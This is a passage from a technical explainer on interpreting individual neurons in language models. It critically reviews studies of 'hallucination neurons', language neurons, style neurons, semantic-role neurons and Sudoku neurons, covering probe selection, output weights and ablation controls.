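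The number of descriptions a neuron receives is a poor count of its meanings. Llama's neuron 12085 in layer 5 has one description in Choi and colleagues' database, about American towns such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla, often near the name of a university. Liu and colleagues give it three: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. Each of these includes the one before, so they could describe one meaning at three levels of breadth, and the last may well be too broad. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more uses than most. Their counts therefore don't contradict the finding by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons in a recent Qwen model have one role that far outweighs the rest.

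### Naming a neuron by what it does to the output

All the descriptions so far concern what activates a neuron. Names can also come from its outgoing weights, which researchers can read without an intervention or a text collection. If $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the score of token $t$, then, leaving aside the model's final rescaling, neuron $i$ directly changes that score by

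$$a_i\,(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_t)$$

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 just before French articles. If the dot product for "le" is 0.8 for the first neuron and −0.5 for the second, the first raises the score of "le" by 2.4 and the second lowers it by 1.5. This is a reason to call the first a promoter of French articles and the second a suppressor. In the toy network with neurons A, B and C, computing the dot products would have immediately revealed the weights 3, 0 and −1.

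The weights can also help us choose between "food" and "French" as the neuron's label. If the tokens it promotes most are "butter" and "oven" in several languages, "food" is the better label. If they are "le", "de" and "est", "French" gains support that doesn't depend on the recipes. This is limited evidence about the neuron's function, because other neurons may cancel its contribution or make it unnecessary.

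*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares names from three sources: top-activating examples, the tokens that the outgoing vector promotes or suppresses most, and the tokens whose scores change most when researchers force the activation to a high value. Only the last requires an intervention. To test whether a name captures a unit's effect, the researchers amplified the unit while the model wrote text, did the same for two random units, and asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the name. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

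For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2's residual stream, names from top examples were right 49.2% of the time and names from the outgoing vector 56.5%. Names from top examples did better on the test with newly written sentences. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, names from top examples passed that test 85.6% of the time and names from the weights 71.2%. Combining the sources generally worked best on both tests. Effects were harder to name in feed-forward layers, where the best methods reached only about 45–50%.

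A feature's input name and output name can differ because the first describes the text that activates the feature and the second describes what its output promotes. One feature was active mostly on text about business and competition, while its output promoted the idea of war. The combination fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features whose two names had both passed their tests, the names were similar for 41%. They described complementary aspects for 23%, the output name was a more general version of the input name for another 23%, and the names had no clear relation for 13%.

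Avrahamy and colleagues go further in reading weights by splitting a neuron's weight vector into parts. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the original vector that give extreme scores to only a few tokens. After finding one, it hides those tokens and searches again, for 50 searches in all. A language model then describes each direction from its tokens and some examples, and combines the descriptions into one for the neuron.

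A language model compared these combined descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons with those of Choi and colleagues. It chose ROTATE's for 63–69% of inputs ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where descriptions written from the very top examples have the least evidence behind them. But the judge was shown only inputs that activate the neuron, so the test, like recall, can't penalise a description for being too broad, and a description that merges dozens of directions is likely to be broad.

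Avrahamy and colleagues also removed individual directions from the neurons' outgoing vectors and had the model put each vector into words. Removing a direction made its tokens 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different direction from the same neuron made them slightly more frequent. This shows that the directions are separate parts of what the neuron adds to the stream, but it doesn't show how much any of them matters when the model writes ordinary text.

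Names that come from weights have limits too. For instance, a list of tokens poorly describes a neuron that tracks position in a sentence. The lists also tend to be less informative for neurons in early layers, whose effects pass through many later layers before reaching the output.

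## Checking whether other neurons carry the same signal

A neuron's label can pass all of these tests and still fit many other neurons equally well. Suppose a model has 200 neurons that are active on French text and little else, and a study reports five of them. All five labels are correct, but they are no evidence for the localisation claim that the model's French depends more on those five neurons than on the other 195.

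Sparse probes make this mistake especially easy because they tend to leave out redundant neurons, so their lists are short even when many neurons carry the signal.

### Two identical neurons

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always have the same activation, and a probe predicts best when their weights add up to 2. The weight could be all on neuron 1, all on neuron 2, or split between them. These options all give the same predictions on every text, so only the penalty on the weights distinguishes them. Sparse probes use an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, while an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

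| Weights of neurons 1 and 2 | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all three splits, so the choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on something as trivial as the order in which the training algorithm updates the weights. The L2 penalty is lowest only when the neurons are weighted equally, because it is higher for one large weight than for two medium ones.

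Real neurons are rarely identical, but nearly identical ones cause much the same problem. If neuron 1 predicts slightly better than neuron 2 in one sample of texts, L1 will tend to keep neuron 1, and a new sample may reverse the choice. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes this as a major drawback of the method, because small changes in the training data lead it to pick different variables.

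Switching to L2 doesn't produce a better list, because L2 gives nearly every neuron some weight. Zou and Hastie's *elastic net* (2005) adds the L1 and L2 penalties. If both count equally, putting a weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of 2 + 4 = 6, and splitting it evenly between two gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the probe keeps both neurons. According to *A Component Lasso* (2013), Zou and Hastie proved that identical variables get equal weights under the elastic net, and that the correlation between two variables limits how far their weights can differ. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) notes that the method is useful for gene activity data because it tends to select related genes together. The elastic net could likewise recover groups of related neurons, but it wouldn't show which of them the model uses.

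Even a perfectly stable selection can be arbitrary. If neuron 2's activation is always twice neuron 1's, a weight of 1 on neuron 2 has the same effect as a weight of 2 on neuron 1. The L1 penalty is smaller for the smaller weight, so neuron 2 will be selected every time, although both neurons carry the same information. Putting all neurons on the same scale before training removes this bias.

### The original hallucination study

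*H-Neurons* selected its neurons with an L1 penalty. They made up about 0.001% to 0.035% of all neurons in each of the six models. In Gemma-3-4B, they were roughly 35 of 348,160. Other researchers have since re-examined the result.

To check whether the selection mattered, the researchers trained a second classifier for each model on an equal number of random neurons. They tested both classifiers on trivia, web questions, biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures an invented medicine. The table gives accuracies in percent for trivia and for the questions about things that don't exist.

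| Model | Trivia: selected | Trivia: random | Invented things: selected | Invented things: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

Across the four kinds of question, the selected neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where they did worse than random neurons and worse than guessing would on a balanced test.

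These results show that the selected neurons predict better than a typical set of the same size, but another set might do as well. If we added a thousand useless neurons to the two-neuron example, neuron 1 would predict much better than a random neuron, but so would neuron 2. A more direct check would be to delete the selected neurons from the data, run the selection again, and see how much accuracy falls.

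The random classifiers already suggest that the signal is fairly widespread. Each used only a handful of randomly chosen neurons, but they were right 56–68% of the time on the trivia test. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because the test had equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers.

*H-Neurons* also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured four kinds of over-compliance: accepting a false premise, following misleading text in the prompt, dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it, and helping with harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though some curves dipped along the way. The researchers concluded that the neurons causally control over-compliance. However, they reported no scaling experiment on random neurons, so the rise could partly come from disturbing the model. They had also selected the neurons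 for predicting false answers to factual questions, not over-compliance.

Hugo Nguyen's replication on Gemma 3 4B, published on a personal project site as *Current results*, adds the missing control, random sets of neurons, to one of these tests. The 38 neurons it selected predicted hallucinations on new questions with 76.5% accuracy, close to the original 76.9%. On the test with misleading text, raising the factor by 1 increased compliance by 2.09 percentage points on average for these neurons, compared with 0.02 points for random sets of 38 neurons. General disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the result is good evidence that the selected neurons influence how readily the model follows misleading text. The influence is modest, since 862 of the 1,000 test items had the same result at every setting.

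The replication also shows that the list of selected neurons depends strongly on the penalty. One neuron had a weight of 12.17, and the next largest weight was 7.39. But according to *Anchor 1 appendix*, a companion page, the probe no longer selected this neuron when Nguyen made the penalty about three times stronger. With a penalty three times weaker, the neuron ranked fifth and the number of selected neurons rose from 38 to 219. On its own it had an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. A large weight in a sparse probe is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's importance, even for prediction.

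### Five checks on the selection

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* re-tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and a related medical model, MedGemma 4B, and found that the selected neurons still detected hallucinations. In Gemma, their AUROC was 0.81 on trivia questions and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on web questions. MedGemma's scores were somewhat lower. The paper also reports larger detection gaps than the original study on trivia and biomedical questions, but the figures aren't comparable because its gaps are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gaps are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

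The researchers then proposed five checks on whether the selected neurons are special. Most have a threshold beyond which a localisation claim is in doubt. The results below are for Gemma. The "overlap" between two lists is the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.

| Check | Cause for concern | Result |
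|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of selected neurons correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| Stability on resampled training data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 | L2's top neurons include under half of L1's selection | 0 to 25% |
| Suppression compared with random neurons from the same layers | Suppressing the selected neurons has no distinct effect | Accuracy 0.472 with selected neurons suppressed, 0.482 with random ones |
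| Overlap between datasets and models | At or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets, with no neuron common to all three |

The figure of 19 out of 22 looks damning, but a correlated neuron need not carry the same information about hallucination. Suppose a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.4 with hallucination and a correlation of 0.7 with some other neuron. The other neuron's correlation with hallucination can then lie anywhere in the range

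$$0.7 \times 0.4 \;\pm\; \sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.4^2)} \;=\; 0.28 \pm 0.65$$

The second neuron could be strongly related to hallucination, unrelated to it, or related in the opposite direction. To find out whether it can replace the first neuron, a researcher would have to swap it into the probe and measure the accuracy.

The same check can also miss neurons that are easy to replace. If a neuron's activation is the sum of four independent and equally variable neurons, its correlation with each is only 0.5, but the four together replace it exactly. In Nguyen's replication, the top-weighted neuron's strongest correlation with any other neuron was 0.49. *Anchor 1 appendix* attributes that neuron's large weight to L1 picking one representative of a correlated group. A correlation of 0.49 is weak evidence for a group of near-copies, but several neurons together could still replace it.

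To check stability, the researchers refitted the probe on five resampled versions of the training data. Each version was drawn with replacement, so it left out about 37% of the original examples on average. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a very similar overlap, 0.467, when they retrained their own hallucination probes with different random seeds. They took this as confirmation of a real signal, but the researchers who ran the re-test treat such a figure as a warning.

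Two random lists of ten neurons out of 348,160 would almost never share even one, so an overlap of 0.47 means that the selection reflects something real. At that overlap, though, each list of ten would include three or four neurons missing from the other. The selection is stable enough for building a detector, but not for supporting a claim about individual neurons.

The comparison of L1 with L2 is the strictest check. The lists had only four to ten neurons, so a neuron that L2 ranked just below the cutoff counted as a disagreement. L2 also splits weight among correlated neurons. If 100 identical neurons need a total weight of 2, each gets 0.02 and ranks below a single neuron with a weight of 0.1, even though the group matters far more. We would therefore expect low agreement when neurons are correlated, so this result adds little to the first check.

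The researchers describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines. The biomedical list had a stability of 0.69 and would have passed with a threshold of 0.65. Most of the other results are far enough from the thresholds that moving the thresholds slightly wouldn't matter.

The comparison between datasets gives the clearest evidence that different neurons can carry the same signal. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, and the trivia and web-question lists shared one. The biomedical and web-question lists shared none, yet a probe trained on web questions had an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions. If hallucination had its own small set of neurons, two searches that both found a transferable signal should have found some of the same neurons.

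### Testing the suppression result

In Gemma, setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on trivia from 0.496 to 0.472, a fall of 2.4 percentage points. Doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, a fall of 1.4 points. The selection therefore accounts for about 1 point. This doesn't establish that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones, although the researchers describe their intervention as confirming it.

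The significance test doesn't address that difference. The researchers used McNemar's test to compare the suppressed model with the unmodified model. This test takes the questions whose result changed and checks whether the changes went mostly one way. The p-value was below 0.001, which shows that suppressing these neurons has an effect, but suppressing random neurons might also give a significant result.

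MedGemma's results on biomedical questions give more reason for doubt. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large. To show that the selected neurons are special, a researcher would need to suppress many random sets and count how often one matches the selected set's effect, much as one compares a selectivity score with scores from shuffled labels.

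Suppressing these neurons lowered the model's measured accuracy, which is also puzzling. If the neurons produced hallucinations, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate or left its correct answers alone. One possible explanation is that the study's grader counts refusals as wrong, so a model that complied less and admitted ignorance more often would appear less accurate. Suppression may also have damaged the model more generally, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't test.

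Two other studies intervened on hallucination neurons and compared the results with random neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi tested three models on 200 new questions in each of six domains. Zeroing the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant, and zeroing random neurons had essentially no effect. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on four sets of medical questions. The effect of steering with hallucination-related activations did not differ significantly from that of the control interventions in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set, though some question sets contained too few errors to detect a modest difference.

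Together, these experiments give some support to the claim about compliance but very little to the claim that suppressing the neurons reduces factual errors, even though the name "hallucination neurons" suggests that it does.

### How widely the signal is spread

Vankadaru and colleagues also measured how many random neurons it takes to match selected ones, using only the layer of each model where detection was best. Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and the two did equally well by about 300 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe.

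The comparison in *H-Neurons* uses sets of about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, and at that size selection makes a large difference. That is useful to someone who wants a small detector that takes little compute, but it can't show that the rest of the model lacks the signal.

However, the evidence from some of the other models is weaker because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled their four sets of questions, which differed greatly in difficulty. Meditron-7B, for instance, hallucinated on 74% of the questions in one set and 5% in another. Given the rates in the paper, a detector that only recognised which set a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77, and the actual probe had 0.796. On two sets of medical exam questions taken separately, Meditron's probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.61. So the random neurons in Meditron may mostly have distinguished exam questions from questions about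 research abstracts.

The evidence is much better for Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe that only recognised the set would reach an AUROC of about 0.67, well below the 0.859 that random neurons reached. Probes trained and tested on a single set scored between 0.79 and 0.97. In that model at least, hundreds of randomly chosen neurons seem to carry information about whether an answer will be wrong.

The chosen neurons also depend on the token position. Vankadaru and colleagues picked the 50 best neurons at each of two positions and found that the lists shared at most about three. They argue that the model keeps the same underlying representation but expresses it through different neurons. As evidence, they show that larger sets of top neurons at the two positions group the questions in similar ways. But neurons that track a question's topic would do the same, so this similarity may have little to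 do with hallucination.

### What survives of the claim

Probes can still detect wrong answers as long as the new questions resemble the ones used for training. In the original study, the re-test and Nguyen's replication, probes using a few dozen neurons or fewer predicted wrong answers to short factual questions, and they often worked on questions from other sources. Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer between more varied tasks, including legal questions, moral judgments and spotting vulnerable code. Their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others.

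Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. They may be right, but their tasks also differ in format. Transfer worked best between law and science, with AUROCs of about 0.7 in both directions. They suggest that both subjects rely on structured reasoning. The law and science tests were also the only ones in the study that were multiple choice with four or five options. Some of the probes may therefore have learned something about how the model answers a particular type of test.

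The claim that only one particular set of neurons carries the signal is wrong. The selected neurons change when the data are resampled, sets with no neurons in common can detect the same errors, and in at least one model a few hundred random neurons do about as well as the best probe.

Neurons with the same activations can have different effects, so correlation alone doesn't show that the model *produces* hallucinations through hundreds of interchangeable neurons. In the toy network, neurons A, B and C had identical activations, but only A raised the score. A sparse probe might have picked any of them, and no check based on correlation would have distinguished A from the other two. Finding a neuron like A requires suppressing the selected neurons and their closely correlated partners separately and comparing the effects. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes a control of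 this kind but leaves it for future work.

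## Switching off neurons chosen by activation

Researchers have run suppression experiments on many other kinds of labelled neuron. Removing almost any large group of neurons does some harm, so the result means little without two comparisons. Removing random neurons from the same layers tests *importance*, which is whether the chosen neurons matter more than others. Measuring other behaviours tests *specificity*, which is whether the harm falls mainly on the behaviour in the label. If removing "French neurons" lowers French and English scores by 10 points each, the neurons may well be important, but the label "French" is wrong.

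### Language neurons and exam scores

Le and Li ran both comparisons on language neurons in LLaMA2-7B. They selected neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese using LAPE, which scores how unevenly a neuron's activity is spread across languages. They set each group to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice exam in each language. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons from the same kinds of module.

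Le and Li also tested neurons selected by *relevance*. This method starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it. They kept neurons whose share in the target language was usually small but occasionally very large. They count each column of a feed-forward layer's weight matrices as a neuron, so some of their units may not be hidden units.

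The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 25 on each exam.

| Neurons set to zero | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Random, as many as for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
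| Random, as many as for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Relevance, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Relevance, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Relevance, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

Removing LAPE's English neurons lowered the English score from 45.79 to 45.76, while removing random neurons lowered it to 42.49. Removing random neurons also did more harm in the other two languages, and the Vietnamese score rose slightly when LAPE's Vietnamese neurons were removed. Random removal may do more harm because a neuron active in only one language has fewer uses than a typical neuron, which may help with any text. The evidence is thin, though, because Le and Li drew only one random set per language and reported no error bars.

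The relevance-selected neurons clearly were important, since removing the English set cost 11 points on the English exam. Le and Li also conclude that such neurons are selective, in that removing them mainly degrades the target language. Their own numbers are much less clear about this. The English set lowered the Vietnamese score by 9.1 points and the Chinese score by 6.7, and those scores had less room to fall because they started closer to 25. As a share of the original margin above guessing, the English exam lost

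$$\frac{45.8-34.8}{45.8-25} \approx 53\%$$

while the Vietnamese exam lost 75% and the Chinese exam 69%. By this measure, the "English" neurons mattered least for English.

Removing the English set also lowered scores on the English and Chinese exams about as much as removing the Vietnamese set did, perhaps because the two sets share many neurons. The effects differed clearly only on the Vietnamese exam, where removing the Vietnamese set left the model scoring slightly below chance. A score that low shows the model can no longer do the exam, but not whether it lost its Vietnamese or its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

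The Chinese set did the least harm to Chinese, lowering the score by 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for English and 3.8 for Vietnamese. It also did worse than random neurons on the metric that Le and Li designed to measure specificity. The metric combines two numbers in the same way as an F1 score:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}}}$$

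Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the fall in the target language's score, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the largest fall in any other language's score, and $S_{\text{target}}$ is the target language's original score. The Chinese set scored 0.08 and its random counterpart 0.15. The English set scored higher, at 0.33, only because it did so much damage overall. Its $P$ was 0.55, and a set that harmed two languages equally would have a $P$ of 0.5.

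The best evidence for a language label comes from a follow-up in which Le and Li removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points, the English score by 2.9 and the Chinese score by 2.2. The English set still looked misnamed, because removing it harmed the chat model's written answers more in Vietnamese than in English. GPT-4o graded those answers from 1 to 10, and the grade fell from 7.0 to 3.2 in Vietnamese and from 8.0 to 5.9 in English.

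### Language neurons and written answers

LAPE's neurons could still matter for tasks other than exams. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested them on two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the part of a passage that answers a question. The researchers trained each model on the task in English, tested it in other languages, and checked the effect of changing the test language's neurons.

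The researchers selected neurons with LAPE and with a second score based on how often a neuron's activation exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold. As printed, the formula for the second score compares each neuron with its own 90th percentile, which almost any neuron exceeds 10% of the time, so they presumably ranked neurons with some other threshold. The two methods selected largely different neurons as language-specific.

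Setting either group to zero hardly affected XNLI, where no accuracy fell by more than 1.6 points, but the results on XQuAD were very different. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Model and language | Unmodified | LAPE neurons at zero | Percentile neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama, Hindi | 64.1 | 49.9 | 62.9 |
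| Llama, Chinese | 77.5 | 63.2 | 78.5 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 74.6 | 45.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 66.9 | 51.7 | 63.8 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 74.9 | 53.3 | 76.2 |

Setting language neurons to zero did not significantly degrade performance on XNLI, and neither did zeroing the percentile neurons on XQuAD. But zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered XQuAD scores by 4 to 30 points, so Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not significantly degrade on these tasks is too broad. Exact-match scores, which require the whole answer to be right, fell even more sharply, for example from 47 to 14 for Chinese in Mistral. However, these scores exaggerate the damage because one extra word makes an answer count as wrong. In another of their experiments, a model had an exact-match score of 0 and an F1 of 61.6.

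Removing LAPE's neurons also significantly raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. This fits the idea that the neurons help the model write in a language more than understand it. An answer on XNLI or a multiple-choice exam is a label, whereas an XQuAD answer is written in the test language. The neurons' location in one run on Llama 3.1 also fits this idea, because more than half of those for six of the seven languages were in the last eight of the 32 layers, close to the output.

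Two things make this explanation less certain. First, Mondal and colleagues didn't remove random neurons on XQuAD, so their only control is the percentile neurons, which may differ from LAPE's neurons in number and layer. Second, Le and Li also had GPT-4o grade open-ended answers, and removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese grade in both of their models. They used an older model family, and their base model scored only 1.9 out of 10 before the removal, so its grade couldn't have fallen far. But their chat model started at 7.0, and its grade also rose.

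Setting the percentile neurons to zero did no apparent harm, but when the researchers held them at their 10th percentiles, Mistral's F1 on Vietnamese questions fell from 74.6 to 6.5. Before treating this fall as evidence about Vietnamese, one would need to know whether holding random neurons at their own 10th percentiles causes a similar fall.

### Important neurons with little selectivity

A search by activation can also miss neurons that matter. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that help a model convert text between a language-specific representation and one shared across languages. They started from the observation that sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors in the middle layers, whatever their language.

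Instead of comparing activations across languages, they scored what each neuron adds to the stream:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{mean}\left[\cos(h + a_i w_{\text{out},i},\, c) - \cos(h,\, c)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the stream just before the feed-forward layer, and $c$ is the centre of the shared region, which they estimated from English sentences and their translations. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means the neuron's contribution moves the stream towards the shared region. The mean is over sample sentences. For each language, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons from layers 1 to 20 of Llama 3 8B, about 0.2% of all its neurons.

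They then set these neurons to zero and asked the model factual questions that it had originally answered well (F1 above 0.5). As a control, they removed 1,000 random neurons from the same layers. In the last column, a value above 0.1 suggests that the neurons' activations are associated with the language.

| Language | Original F1 | Change, selected neurons | Change, random neurons | Association with the language |
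|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

Because the questions were ones the model had answered well, some drop in performance was likely after any change. But the same effect would have appeared when random neurons were switched off, and that did little harm. So the targeted neurons were important, especially for Dutch and Italian. Yet their activations had almost no association with those two languages, so LAPE would probably have rejected most of them.

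The Dutch and Italian lists had an overlap of 0.75, meaning they shared about 857 of their 1,000 neurons, so it would be a mistake to call them "Dutch neurons" or "Italian neurons". Tezuka and Inoue say the neurons move representations towards the shared region, and removing them did make translations of the same sentence harder to distinguish from unrelated sentences. The question-answering test doesn't show that they do only this. A useful check would be to remove the Italian set and ask questions in English, which should need much less conversion.

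### Literary-style neurons

Enkhbayar's study of literary style found, more surprisingly, that removing neurons associated with good prose improved the model's writing. The study counts 27,122 neurons in GPT-2 Medium that respond differently to Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and to GPT-4's imitations. That count uses a significance threshold of 0.05, although the methods section gives a much stricter one of about 0.00000001, corrected for multiple tests. The threshold matters less for the removal experiments, since they used the neurons with the largest differences.

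Enkhbayar set some of these neurons to zero, had the model continue three sentences from the story, and gave the continuations a style score. The table shows how the score changed as more neurons in layer 21 were set to zero. The unmodified model scored 0.793.

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | almost none |
| 5 | 8.0% worse |
| 10 | 10.8% better |
| 20 | 14.0% better |
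| 50 | 25.7% better |

Removing neurons from several layers at once worsened the score in every combination tested, by 1.8% to 20.7%. When Enkhbayar removed ten neurons one at a time, four removals lowered the score, one of them by 32.6%, but the average effect was an 8.8% improvement. Some of this variation is probably noise, because there were only three prompts and the model's output is partly random. Enkhbayar could have measured the noise by generating many continuations from the unmodified model, or by removing random neurons, but reports neither.

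The score is also a poor measure of prose quality. It rises with short words, long sentences and frequent commas, and no person read the results. A damaged model that wrote "and so, it was, and he was, and so" for a page would score very well. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the metric may explain some of the paradox.

Another of the paper's experiments makes this more likely. When Enkhbayar multiplied the activations of Melville-preferring neurons by 2.5, the share of short words rose from 38% to 46%, sentences grew from 18.4 to 21.8 words, and commas became more frequent. These changes raise the style score. If removing such neurons and amplifying them both raise the score, it may simply rise when the model is disturbed.

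The prompts are also a problem, because GPT-2 had evidently memorised some of *Bartleby*. Given the story's opening, the unmodified model continued with Melville's own phrase, "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men". Removing neurons may therefore have disrupted its recall of the story without changing its general style. Enkhbayar is right that a neuron can respond to literary text without helping the model write it, but this experiment doesn't establish that these neurons make the model's prose worse.

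### Agent and time neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. In "The dog took a walk yesterday", the dog is the agent and "yesterday" gives the time. They trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the token vectors, on Wikipedia text. In each layer, they found the main patterns of variation in the neurons' activations, kept those that differed between roles, and selected the neurons that contributed most to those patterns.

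The researchers set these neurons' weights to zero, trained the model to answer questions about sentences, and compared its scores with those of an intact model. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on questions about the same role.

| Neurons removed | 0.4M | 3.2M | 19M | 57M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |

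Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons matter at every size, while agent neurons help in small models but interfere in larger ones. They acknowledge that each number comes from a single training run, and the test sets also appear to have been very small. About 8.2% of the questions concerned time, so a 500-question test would have had about 41 of them, each accounting for 2.4 points. The four results for time neurons would then come from one, two, one and two questions. The agent results also fit a test of this size, since each of about 104 agent questions would account for 0.96 points, and 15 of them for 14.4.

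The models also scored very low on this test before any neurons were removed. The largest model scored 5.4% overall, although the same kind of model scored 65.8% in the paper's main experiment. Its score on agent questions rose from 9.6% to 24.0% without the agent neurons, which is still low. Because each model was trained after the removal, the rise could easily be due to chance differences between training runs.

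Griffiths and Musolesi ran a much better version of the experiment on existing models. They left each model's weights fixed, trained only a small question-answering component on top, and then set the chosen neurons to zero without further training. They repeated this with five random seeds and compared the results with those from removing random neurons.

| Model | Role | Change, selected neurons | Change, random neurons |
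|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Agent | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | Time | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Agent | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Time | −3.9 ± 1.6 | +0.4 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70M | Agent | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | Agent | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Agent | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-410M | Time | −1.2 ± 0.9 | +0.2 ± 0.3 |

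These results do not fully support either of the original conclusions. Removing time neurons had no clear effect in GPT-2 Small, and the effect of removing agent neurons shrank to about zero in larger models but did not reverse. However, the agent neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M were clearly important, which is one of the better results for neurons chosen by activation in a language model.

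The random controls show only that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. The paper says they confirm that the effect is specific to the role, but they can't, because the table would look the same if removing the agent neurons had also lowered scores on time and location questions by 9 points. To show that the effect is specific, the researchers would have to remove each role's neurons and report the scores for all the roles.

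### Sudoku neurons

The strongest evidence for a label comes from a model that only solves Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5.

The easiest move in Sudoku, called a naked single, is to fill a cell that has only one possible digit left. Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the last feed-forward layer for neurons that detect such cells. For each neuron and cell, they calculated the neuron's mean activation when the cell had exactly one possible digit. They also calculated its mean activation for each other number of possible digits, and subtracted the highest of these means from the one-digit mean.

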